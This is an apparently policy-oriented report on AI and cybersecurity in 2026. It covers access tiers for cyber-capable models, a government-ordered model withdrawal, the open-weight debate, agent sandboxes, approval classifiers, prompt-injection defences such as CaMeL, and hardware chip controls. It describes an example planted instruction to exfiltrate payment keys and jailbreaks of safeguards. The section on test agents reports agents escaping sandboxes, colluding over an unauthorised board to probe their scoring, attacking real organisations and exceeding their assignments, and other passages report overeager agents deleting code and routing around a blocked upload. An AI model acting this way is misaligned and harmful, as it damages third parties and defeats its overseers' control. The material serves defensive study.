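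Still, a limited release of a model can protect people who never get access to it. In *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, writes that Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 bugs in a single release of Firefox. Those fixes benefited everyone who installed that version of the browser.

Both companies have since divided access into tiers. In late 2026 the main rules were:

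| Tier | Who can apply | Intended work | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations with paid accounts | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Work for clients needs separate approval |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Up to 75 people, with proof of expertise |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations | Testing critical systems such as power grids | Up to 25 people, reviewed with the US government |
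| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis, checking patches | The newest models keep their standard safeguards |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Businesses | Advanced security tests and vulnerability research | The newest cyber model needs further approval |

An independent researcher can get help with malware from OpenAI or Anthropic, but can't get their strongest tools. OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol refuse less only for customers approved for Daybreak Red, which individuals can't apply for. In its *Cyber Verification Program*, Anthropic asks small testing firms without industry accreditation for at least a year of business registration, two certified testers and evidence of recent work. An established firm will find this easy, but a new one may not, even if its staff are just as good.

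Some organisations may not get access at all. An October 2026 version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* says the company considers whether a government could force an organisation to hand over its access, and takes more care with those that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. This lowers the risk of misuse, but it may exclude an honest hospital's defenders because of the country they work in. Android's developer verification raises a similar problem for dissidents.

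Approval also takes time. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and on Red Team Access within two weeks, but says high demand is slowing Red Team decisions. On most of its business products, an administrator then has to turn the access on. OpenAI also leaves the reduced safeguards off until someone enables them. A company that applies only after a break-in may not get access in time, so Hugging Face's advice to prepare a model in advance applies to hosted models too.

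Verification brings its own security problems. A criminal who steals a verified account gets a model with fewer safeguards, so the account needs better protection than an ordinary one. OpenAI began requiring individual Daybreak users to have hardware security keys in September 2026, and Anthropic requires short-lived credentials. Anthropic normally keeps data from customers in the programme to look for misuse, though some can get an exemption. A company investigating a break-in may not want to give a provider its attack logs and any passwords they contain.

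Helton's *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* compares these checks with banks' checks on their customers. Banks learn what is normal for each customer and look for exceptions. This is harder with security testers, because their normal work looks like crime. Both companies warn that approved users will still meet some refusals. Verified access is probably the best remedy for wrongful refusals, but a defender who depends on it still needs the provider's permission.

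### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using them, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order took effect immediately, and the company couldn't check its users' nationality that quickly, so it turned off both models for everyone.

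The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic later tested other models and found that many less capable ones could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration.

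Anthropic is not a neutral judge of its own safeguards, but the government published no evidence against its account. Sacks said the company had refused to fix the problem. Krikorian noted that no public evidence showed who was right, and complained that the government had set no threshold for withdrawing a model and offered no way to contest the decision. He still believed the officials who said the models' abilities were dangerous.

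The government lifted the order after 18 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls*. Some American organisations had regained access to Mythos 5 by then, and Fable 5 became available to everyone again on 1 July. Anthropic had added a classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging.

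More than 80 security leaders, led by Alex Stamos, called the shutdown reckless. They argued that it took tools away from defenders without removing the danger, because similar abilities were available elsewhere. The digital-rights group EFF made much the same point and compared the order with the export controls on encryption software that it had fought in the 1990s. It also suspected that the government was punishing Anthropic for refusing to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous killing and for spying on Americans.

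If the bypass had given strangers the full abilities of Mythos 5, each day the hosted model stayed online could have led to more attacks, and a government might have had to act before it could publish its evidence. Being able to withdraw a hosted model is a safety advantage over open weights, but it is also a single point of failure. The June order showed that a possibly minor flaw could trigger a withdrawal.

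A defender can reduce the risk by keeping an alternative ready. Anthropic's other models kept working, so a customer who had tested Opus 4.8 could switch to it. A model from another provider protects against more kinds of failure, and a downloaded model keeps working even if every provider cuts the customer off. Dawn reported growing interest in open models after the order. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, the combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI fell from 55% to 33% between January and June, though most of that fall probably has other causes, such as price, because the order came only in mid-June.

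### The dispute over open-weight models

By July, the US government was also considering action against open-weight models, including a ban, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach*. Senior officials threatened sanctions against Chinese AI companies. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter dated 24 July, urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) reported that the letter had 235 signatories by 2 August. They included OpenAI, which mostly sells closed models.

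The letter argues that closed models are "not inherently safe", because people can break into or misuse them. The attack on Hugging Face supports this. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) points out that the attackers were closed models whose developer had reduced their refusals for a test, while the defenders had to use models that still had their refusals in place.

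Anthropic didn't sign, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had never sought a ban and called open models without dangerous abilities "a public good", as Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports. He thought a ban on Chinese models would do little, because law-abiding American businesses are unlikely to be the ones who want to misuse them. He admitted this ban would shield Anthropic from competition, but said that had never been his aim.

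Anthropic also proposed keeping powerful chips away from authoritarian governments, stopping companies from training on a model's answers on an industrial scale to copy its abilities, and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Amodei worried most about biology. He thought a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a defence would take years even if everything went well.

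The two sides are partly talking about different dangers. The letter's claim that defenders need models as good as the attackers' is strong for software, where a defender can use the same model to find a flaw and often issue a patch within days. The claim is much weaker for biology, because a model can't manufacture and deliver vaccines. Amodei said tests should settle such questions, and the letter's signatories could accept that without giving up their claim about software.

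They might still object to the tests. Mishcon de Reya notes that a large company can afford them more easily than a small open-source team. Anthropic would exempt smaller developers whose models fall below a threshold of ability. Mishcon de Reya considers this the right structure but doesn't want AI companies to set the threshold alone. The tests would also be harder for open models to pass if they measure what a model can do after someone has removed its safeguards, since no current method reliably prevents removal. A rule that formally treats open and closed models alike could therefore stop the release of the most capable open ones.

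Anthropic's best evidence for hosting models is that it lets a provider see misuse. CBS News reports that Anthropic found people using Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. It banned and reported the accounts and used what it learned to improve its safeguards. In November 2025 Anthropic had also described an espionage campaign that used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers told Claude that they worked for a security company and were doing defensive tests. Similar claims made models more suspicious of the students in the competition. Anthropic noticed the attackers' activity, closed their accounts and warned the victims.

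A developer can't monitor a model that people run on their own machines. Mindgard, a security company, bypassed the safeguards of Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 and obtained instructions for making bombs and nerve agents. Moonshot would have had no way of knowing if a criminal had done the same in private. Even on hosted models, monitoring reveals only the misuse that the provider recognises, and in the espionage case a few of the break-ins had already succeeded. Someone whose account is closed can also move to an open-weight model, so the value of monitoring depends partly on how good those models are.

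### What a few months' delay is worth

AISI found that Chinese open-weight models released in mid-April 2026 were four to seven months behind GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 at cyberattacks, depending on the measure (Uren, 2026, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*). The gap may have changed since then. Moonshot's later Kimi K3 appears to be a significant advance, while the US and Chinese governments are both considering restrictions that could slow the release of new open models.

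If the gap stays about this size, keeping a dangerous ability behind a provider's safeguards will delay attackers by a few months. After that, anyone with the hardware can download a model with a similar ability and remove its refusals. The delay may be longer for people who lack the hardware or skill to run a large model, and the restriction does little to stop a state that can train its own.

A head start of a few months can be very useful if defenders spend it fixing software. Wrongful refusals therefore do more harm than they first appear to, because a defender who can't use the best model loses part of that time. The 18-day withdrawal took up 8% to 15% of a lead of four to seven months. But access alone isn't enough. By late May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 vulnerabilities in 281 open-source projects, and the projects had patched only 97. Krikorian thinks the real shortage is of people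 to check the reports and write the patches. Schneier adds that many devices can't be patched or never will be, and for their owners a delay only postpones the danger.

AISI's figures cover only cyberattacks, so the gap in biology could be larger or smaller. If it is similar, a delay of four to seven months would be far too short to build the defences that Amodei says would take years.

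## Limits on an agent's tools and runtime environment

A company that uses AI agents has to decide what to let them do on its machines. An agent without limits can do anything the employee running it can do. Limits on its tools and runtime environment usually make the host safer, but some work much better than others, and a few create new weaknesses.

### One command from start to finish

Suppose the company's coding agent is still looking for the cause of the failing payment test and needs a missing package. The model sends the harness a shell command to install it.

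Before running a command, the harness compares it with its rules. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes this check in auto mode, where a classifier approves or blocks actions in place of the user. The harness runs tools that only read or search without further checks. It does the same for edits inside the project folder, which the user can review later, and for most actions that match a rule the user has written. Other shell commands and web requests go to the classifier. Without auto mode, Claude Code asks the user before it runs a command or changes a file.

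Once the command is approved, the operating system runs it and enforces any sandbox, blocking the installer from writing outside the permitted folders. The network filter passes the installer's request for the package only if the package server is on the list of permitted domains. The harness then returns the output to the model, which chooses its next step. In auto mode, Anthropic scans the output for planted instructions before the model sees it and adds a warning if it finds any.

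The early checks are based on what a command appears to do, while the sandbox and the network filter limit what it can do. Installers often run code written by the package's author, so an employee who approves the installation hasn't seen everything that will run, but the sandbox still limits that code.

### Instructions hidden in what an agent reads

An attacker can misuse the agent without access to the laptop. Suppose a customer's bug report includes a line telling AI assistants to send the company's payment keys to a certain web address. The model receives the employee's request and the bug report as text in the same input, and it may obey both. If it does, the harness carries out the resulting command with the employee's permissions, so the attacker can use the employee's access without stealing a password. This is an indirect prompt injection, which *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill,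 Semler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes from a direct one, where the user supplies the malicious text.

Researchers often measure the danger of planted instructions with AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do jobs such as banking and office work while some of the data they read contains such instructions. *SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) found that 31% of the attacks succeeded against an undefended agent running GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024.

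Newer models can resist attacks much better. Anthropic commissioned a test from Trajectory Labs, which tuned its attacks against an older Claude model and didn't show them to Anthropic. With all approvals switched off, the attacks succeeded about 0.09% of the time against Anthropic's latest models and 19% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

A low success rate for one set of attacks may not last, because attackers can adapt. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports tests of DeepSeek-v4-Pro with a filter that looks for planted instructions. The filter stopped all the standard attacks, but attacks generated by AutoDojo succeeded 8.2% of the time. The filter also cut the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed from 89.5% to 54.4%.

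The risk also depends on how much the user's request leaves to the agent. In banking tasks with another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, AutoDojo's attacks succeeded 66.7% of the time when the user let the agent choose what to do, and 13.9% when the user specified the task fully. So an employee who asks an agent to "deal with this invoice" probably takes a bigger risk than one who names the payee and the amount.

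Agents can also do damage when nobody is attacking them. Anthropic logs such incidents when they happen to its own staff. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches of code on a shared server, another uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster, and a third tried to alter a production database. Anthropic attributes these incidents to "overeager" models that took more initiative than the user wanted. A limit that blocks the action helps whether the cause is an attacker or an overeager model.

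### Approval prompts

Asking the user before each risky action would be the safest choice if users read the prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so the high rate doesn't by itself show carelessness.

In an experiment for Anthropic, a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for what they knew only as a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

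The testers caught only six commands that the classifier missed. If both had checked every command, they would have stopped 943, compared with 937 for the classifier alone. However, the testers worked in a test environment where a mistake couldn't hurt them. Developers might take more care with their own company's database, though they also see far more prompts than anyone in a short study.

Users seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. They reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of single actions. They presumably rejected some of those plans because they were unhelpful rather than dangerous, but the difference still suggests that a company would do better to ask its staff about a few important decisions than about every command.

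Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions where users approved actions by hand and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different work. Another limitation is that an AI model graded the sessions.

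### A classifier in place of the user

The classifier judges whether the user authorised an action. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. This prevents the agent's explanations from misleading the classifier and text planted in a web page from reaching it directly. But the missing information also means that the classifier sometimes can't tell where a detail came from. If an agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier can't check whether the agent looked up the job or made it up.

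One system screens actions in two stages. A fast first stage blocks anything doubtful, and a slower second stage reconsiders what the first one blocked. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two together blocked 0.4%. But adding the second stage let more dangerous actions through. The full system missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data and 17% of 52 real overeager actions. Because the real sample was so small, the true miss rate for overeager actions could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

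In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. Anthropic recommends that users carefully review changes to important systems themselves rather than rely on auto mode.

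The Trajectory Labs test also covered agents with these automatic checks switched on. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. Almost none had succeeded without it, so the test provides little evidence of how much protection auto mode adds against prompt injection. OpenAI's equivalent, Auto-review, had a clearer benefit for GPT-5.6 Sol, cutting the success rate from 19% to 5.8%. OpenAI has since released a new version.

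### Lists, sandboxes and virtual machines

A list of permitted tools works automatically and consistently, but one broad entry can make the rest pointless. In June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking. Anthropic found that 5% allowed any command, and another 43% had rules for programs such as Python. Python can start any other program, so permission to run any Python code is in effect permission to run anything. Claude Code's auto mode ignores rules that broad.

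A sandbox restricts what an agent can access, regardless of what the user meant. If a company's agent can reach only the project folder, an injected instruction can't make it read passwords stored elsewhere on the laptop unless the sandbox has a flaw. But the instruction can still make the agent damage the project. Similarly, a network filter that lets an agent contact GitHub to fetch code may also let it publish the company's code there. At Anthropic, after an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, it tried to post the report on a public code-sharing site, and auto mode stopped it.

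A sandbox stops nearly everything outside its boundary and nothing inside it, so its value depends on where the owner draws the boundary. A percentage like those reported for classifiers would therefore be a poor measure of its protection. Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability, and any task that needs the network or the host requires an opening in the sandbox. An employee whose work is repeatedly blocked may ask for so many openings that granting them would leave little protection.

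A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own operating system. A container, which is more common, shares the core of the host's operating system, so a flaw there may let a program escape. To escape from a virtual machine, a program usually has to exploit a flaw in the much smaller layer that simulates the hardware. Deleting the virtual machine after each task also removes anything an intruder left in it. However, a virtual machine uses more memory than a container, and the agent can't use the host's files and programs unless someone copies them in. Copying in the user's passwords as well would remove much of the protection.

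### Keeping instructions apart from data

CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, tries to stop planted text from giving the agent orders at all. It builds on an idea of Simon Willison's from 2023, which divides the work between two models. A privileged model reads the user's request and plans the task but never sees untrusted data. A quarantined model reads that data but has no tools. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain that the privileged model writes its plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. For a request to tell Bob about a meeting, the plan might be:

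```
notes = read_file("team-notes")
address = quarantined_model("Find Bob's email address", notes)
send_email(to=address, body="The meeting is at 3")
```

An interpreter, which is an ordinary program, runs the three lines. Someone who has tampered with the notes can't add a fourth line that emails the payroll, because the plan was complete before anyone opened the notes. They can still insert a false address for Bob, so CaMeL labels each value with where it came from and who may read it. CaMeL checks those labels against the owner's policies before each tool runs. One policy might forbid sending confidential text to an address taken from an untrusted file.

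Results on AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini show how much protection each defence gave and what it cost:

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1% | 31.5% | Ma and Schmid |
| Repeating the user's request after the untrusted text | 63.2% | 14.7% | *AgentSys* |
| A detector for planted instructions | 40.6% | 6.8% | *AgentSys* |
| SecureClaw | 60.8% | 0.6% | Ma and Schmid |
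| CaMeL | 30.0% | 0% | *AgentSys* |

The rows come from two papers with different test set-ups, and each paper was promoting its own defence, so small differences mean little. But *AgentSys* (2026) also concludes that CaMeL's rigid plans reduce the agent's usefulness by more than half, whereas *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's task performance as comparable to that of an undefended agent. The choice of model probably explains much of the disagreement. CaMeL needs a model that can write a correct program before seeing any data, and GPT-4o-mini is weak at this. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models and found that the loss of usefulness from their own version of CaMeL tended to shrink as models improved, and was modest for the strongest.

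Ma and Schmid's SecureClaw is less rigid. For example, when the agent opens an invoice, a trusted program keeps the original and gives the agent a short summary and a reference number. The agent can propose sending the invoice to a manager, but only a separate program can send it, after checking that the policy has approved that exact recipient and document. If a hijacked agent changes the recipient after approval, the program does not send the invoice, but the agent can still do something foolish that the policy allows.

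Planning in advance is harder for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write out a response to every situation it could foresee, such as a cookie notice or a failed click. The plans averaged about 41 tool calls, compared with five in AgentDojo. Of the 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without protection, the protected system completed 28% on the first attempt and 57% within five attempts. It used 1.88 times as many tokens as the unprotected agent.

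Attackers could still influence which branch of the plan the agent followed. In one test, an advertisement disguised as a cookie notice led the agent to click through to the attacker's site. Foerster and colleagues tried two extra checks and found ways to bypass both. Ordinary CaMeL policies don't help much here, because a click at certain coordinates might log the user in or delete a file, and the policies can't distinguish between the two.

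### Agents that give orders to other agents

CaMeL's protection can also fail when one protected agent gives work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues planted an instruction in a database of job applicants to email the data to an outsider, then asked a group of three agents to send Julie a summary of the applicants on Slack. The first agent fetched the data and the coordinating agent had it summarised, without either changing its plan. But the coordinator then put the summary into its request to the third agent, which treated the whole request as a trusted instruction from its user and emailed the data to the outsider.

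The proposed solution is to send instructions and untrusted data between agents separately. In a larger test, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with the separate channels. The separate channels added little protection on this benchmark, but without them, an attacker who knows about the gap could target it. The same problem affects Anthropic's classifier, since a subagent receives its instructions from another agent and not from the user. The classifier therefore checks each task when the main agent hands it over and again when the result comes back.

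### Test agents that got out

The worst known isolation failures of 2026 happened during AI developers' own tests, without any instructions planted by outsiders. In one, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face. According to Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), the attack involved a previously unknown flaw and began when a model broke out of its sandbox during a test of hacking ability. The breach lasted four days without human direction.

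METR, a research group that tests AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour and reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised shared board. About 700 of them joined the attack, which METR thought was mainly an attempt to find out how the test would score them. The isolation therefore failed to separate the agents from the internet or from each other, so they could share what they found.

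Anthropic's failures came from misconfigured tests. On 30 July, it disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations in tests going back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. One model, Mythos 5, had published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. If a test's isolation is set up incorrectly, a model told to attack everything in reach can do real damage.

The UK AI Security Institute ran its tests in a simulation, so no real system was at risk. According to The Next Web, the institute tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with its cyber classifiers switched off. In 29.2% of runs, the model completed a software supply-chain attack on targets outside its assignment without being asked. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%. Telling an agent which systems are off limits is therefore a poor substitute for blocking its access to them.

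An ordinary company doesn't ask its agents to hack anything, and it normally uses models with their safeguards on, so its risk is lower. But an agent that treats a blocked connection as a problem to solve could behave similarly on a smaller scale. The Cloud Security Alliance advises companies to treat every agent as an insider with privileged but limited access. In the laptop example, this would mean giving the agent its own account and short-lived credentials that don't work on the company's other systems.

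### When a limit weakens the host

The best-documented side effect of these limits is that users who have to answer dozens of approval prompts may switch them off altogether. A strict limit can therefore leave the host less protected than a milder one that users keep on. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. It also reports that Gusto, a payroll software company, adopted auto mode because prompt fatigue was pushing its engineers to skip the checks.

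A virtual machine can hide an intruder from the host's security software, which normally can't monitor the programs running inside it. In 2020 the security company Sophos described an attack in which the Ragnar Locker gang installed a virtual machine on a victim's computer and ran its ransomware inside it. Security software on the host detected only a legitimate program changing files. In 2025 another company, Bitdefender, found a group of spies hiding their tools in a small Linux virtual machine on Windows PCs.

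Those attackers brought or switched on their own virtual machines, so the cases aren't evidence that agents' virtual machines have caused break-ins. But a company that runs agents in virtual machines gives an intruder a place to hide, because staff expect to see those machines running. The company can reduce the problem by running a monitoring tool inside each virtual machine it controls and recording the traffic that leaves the machine. If a vendor ships a sealed virtual machine, the company may be able to monitor only the traffic.

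The programs that enforce limits often need high privileges, so a flaw in one can be worse than a flaw in the program it confines. In 2019 the developers of runc, which starts containers for Docker and many similar systems, disclosed a flaw that let a malicious container take control of the host. Ma and Schmid acknowledge that SecureClaw's guarantees don't hold if an attacker compromises its trusted components. These risks are a reason to keep such components small and up to date, but not to run an agent without them, since an unconfined agent wouldn't need to find a flaw.

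Limits can also block repairs and defensive work. If the network filter doesn't permit a package server, an agent can't fetch the fixed version of a vulnerable library. Nikolaou and colleagues describe a policy that requires approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network. CaMeL checks policies only when each tool runs, so a long plan without an approval step would fail at the end, and an infected computer would stay connected in the meantime. Their extension of CaMeL checks the whole plan before it starts and has the model repair any violations, but this check sometimes rejects safe plans.

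Little public evidence links break-ins to agent limits that blocked an update or a security tool. The closest documented case is Hugging Face's investigation, where the obstacle was the hosted models' own safeguards. An owner who sets the limits can add an exception within minutes if someone with the authority to do so is available during an emergency.

Auto mode gives owners much of this control even though Anthropic runs the classifier. Anthropic writes the fixed part of the classifier's instructions, and the customer can define which systems to trust, what to block and which exceptions to allow. The classifier is designed never to approve some actions, such as sending secrets outside the company, but a user can leave auto mode or run the command by hand. An organisation's administrators can switch auto mode off entirely.

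### Amazon and Perplexity

Websites also try to restrict agents, and the user can't change a website's rules. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a browser called Comet whose assistant can log in to a customer's Amazon account and place orders. Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that it wouldn't allow this. Perplexity declined to use an identifier that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). Amazon sued in November 2025 under federal and Californian computer-crime laws.

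Amazon said that Perplexity's AI shopping assistant covertly entered private customer accounts and posed security risks. Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to keep agents out because they "don't have eyeballs" for its advertising, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*. They could both be right, since outside sellers and reviewers write much of the text on a shopping site, which exposes a logged-in agent to prompt injection, and Amazon loses money if its customers stop seeing advertisements.

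In March 2026 a district judge ordered Perplexity to keep its agent off Amazon. The Ninth Circuit appeals court put that order on hold within days, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026), and overturned it on 4 August. According to McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), the court reasoned that the federal law at issue applies to a person who gains access to a computer. Because the assistant is a tool, that person was the customer, not Perplexity. The judges were also concerned that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary users of agents to criminal charges.

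Amazon asked the court to reconsider, arguing that the ruling had weakened website owners' ability to set terms for "potentially destructive AI agents", according to MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*. On 10 September the court rejected Amazon's latest attempt to block the agent, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports. Perplexity's agent can therefore keep shopping on Amazon while the case continues in the district court.

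The ruling didn't decide whether Perplexity might be liable under other laws, and the court noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. Eric Goldman, a law professor who commented on McCarthy's article, pointed out that this could expose Perplexity's customers to claims from Amazon. He also thought websites need some power to turn away hostile visitors but will claim more than they need.

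When Amazon blocks an agent from its servers, it limits the use of its own machines and doesn't make the customer's laptop any less secure. A court order against Perplexity goes further because it removes a function from software on the customer's own computer, and the customer can't restore it.

Hiding an agent's identity from Amazon also weakens security. If Amazon could tell when an agent was placing an order, it could ask the customer to confirm unusual purchases, which would help against prompt injection. But it could also block every agent except its own. Customers can get some of the protection without Amazon's help by using an agent that asks before it spends money. They might read the question if they get only one per purchase.

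## Restrictions built into AI chips

A company can loosen most of the limits on its own agents when those limits interfere with its work. It couldn't loosen a limit built into an AI chip, because the chip's designer or a government would control that limit. Researchers have proposed chips that prove their location, stop working without renewed permission, or report how much computation they have done.

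Regulators like the idea of building restrictions into AI chips partly because people can't copy chips the way they copy model weights. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reports ideas from an August 2024 workshop of hardware, AI and policy researchers. It notes that a few companies control the supply of AI chips, and that high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023. A rule covering only those chips would leave almost every other computer unaffected.

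The United States already restricts exports of the best AI chips to China. Smugglers still took an estimated 140,000 chips there in 2024, according to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which defends a bill on chip tracking.

### Timing a signal

Location verification relies on a landmark, which is a trusted server in a known place. The landmark sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a private key stored inside it and sends the signature back. The landmark checks the signature, which shows that this particular chip replied, and measures how long the exchange took. If the round trip took time t, the chip's distance d from the landmark can't be more than

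`d = c × t / 2`

where c is the speed of light, about 300 km per millisecond. A reply within one millisecond therefore puts the chip at most 150 km away.

A smuggler can delay a chip's reply but can't make it travel faster than light, so the reply time sets a maximum distance between the chip and the landmark. The nearest part of China is about 2,000 km from Singapore, and a signal would take at least 13 milliseconds to get there and back. If a landmark in Singapore gets a reply within 10 milliseconds of sending a request, the chip isn't in China.

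Location checks that time a chip's signed reply can overestimate its distance even without tampering, because cables take detours, signals travel more slowly in optical fibre, and signing takes time. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says the method can place a chip within about 50 miles. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, of about 20 miles at best. Either is precise enough to tell Singapore from China, but not always to tell which side of a border a chip is on.

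This method needs only a software or firmware update, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund says prototypes already work on Nvidia's H100 chips. Its weak point is the private key. University teams extracted keys from some server processors in 2025. Someone who did the same with an AI chip could put its key in an ordinary computer next to the landmark, and that computer could reply while the real chip ran in China.

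### Permission to keep running

A government can't reliably send an "off" signal to a smuggled chip that is offline in an unknown place. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, therefore proposes chips that stop by themselves unless permission keeps arriving. Each chip would contain thousands of small circuits called security blocks, which would work like this:

1. A block generates a random 128-bit number, called a nonce, that it will use only once.
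2. The chip passes the nonce to an authoriser, probably through the chip's owner. Petrie leaves open who the authoriser would be, but suggests a national regulator or a group of countries with a treaty.
3. The authoriser uses its private key to sign a licence that is valid only for that nonce.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key fixed in its circuits, and adds a set amount to its usage allowance.
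5. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. When it reaches zero, the block stops doing its part of the chip's work.

Each block controls something simple but essential, such as which way data moves through the chip. To use the chip without a licence, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Petrie estimates that a block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of a chip with 80 billion. His design is meant to prevent the unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more, so unlocking one chip in a laboratory wouldn't defeat it.

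Petrie would also include other kinds of block in case someone breaks the cryptography. One kind shares 10,000 secret bits with the authoriser, and each licence must contain 50 of those bits, as specified by the block. After 100 licences, an eavesdropper would know at most half the secret. They would typically have to guess 25 of the next 50 bits, which could take 2²⁵ (about 34 million) attempts, or about a year if the block allowed one attempt per second.

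The off-switch might also benefit owners somewhat, because thieves would have less reason to steal chips if the authoriser refused to license stolen ones.

### Counting the computation

In 2023 a US executive order, since revoked, required developers to tell the government about any AI system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that hardware could make such reports trustworthy. For example, a chip's firmware could count the operations in a training run and sign the total. An auditor would check the signatures and add up the totals from all the chips. If 50,000 chips each did 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, they would pass the old threshold in about 58 days.

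A total doesn't show what the computation was for, and a developer could do part of the work on chips that don't report. The workshop report therefore discusses also checking which chips are connected to each other. Encrypted links between chips could help with this and enforce a limit on how many chips work together. They could also make it harder to steal weights or training data, so the links that restrict an owner might also protect it.

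Workload reports can expose trade secrets, since a rival that saw them could work out when a developer was training a large model. Chip companies might want these reports for commercial reasons. O'Gara and colleagues mention customers who breach Nvidia's terms by training AI on its gaming chips, which are cheaper than its data-centre chips. Detecting this would protect Nvidia's prices but wouldn't make the customers' computers any safer.

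### Stolen keys, bad updates and outages

The details would depend on the final design, but the three mechanisms would probably fail in different ways:

| | Location check | Off-switch | Workload report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the private keys | Each chip, with the manufacturer holding the key that certifies them | The authoriser | Each chip, with the manufacturer holding the key that certifies them |
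| What a stolen key allows | False locations | Unlimited licences | False totals |
| What a flawed update could do | Report wrong locations or let an intruder into the server | Stop licences from reaching the chip | Report wrong totals or reveal details of the work |
| What happens if the service fails | The chip keeps running, but nobody can confirm where it is | The chip stops when its allowance runs out | The chip keeps running, and its reports arrive late |

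Someone who stole the off-switch key could run any chip that trusts it, but couldn't use it to read an owner's data. An attacker could disable the chips only by destroying every copy of the key, which Petrie acknowledges would be permanent. He recommends keeping backups in several places, though this also gives thieves more places to steal the key from.

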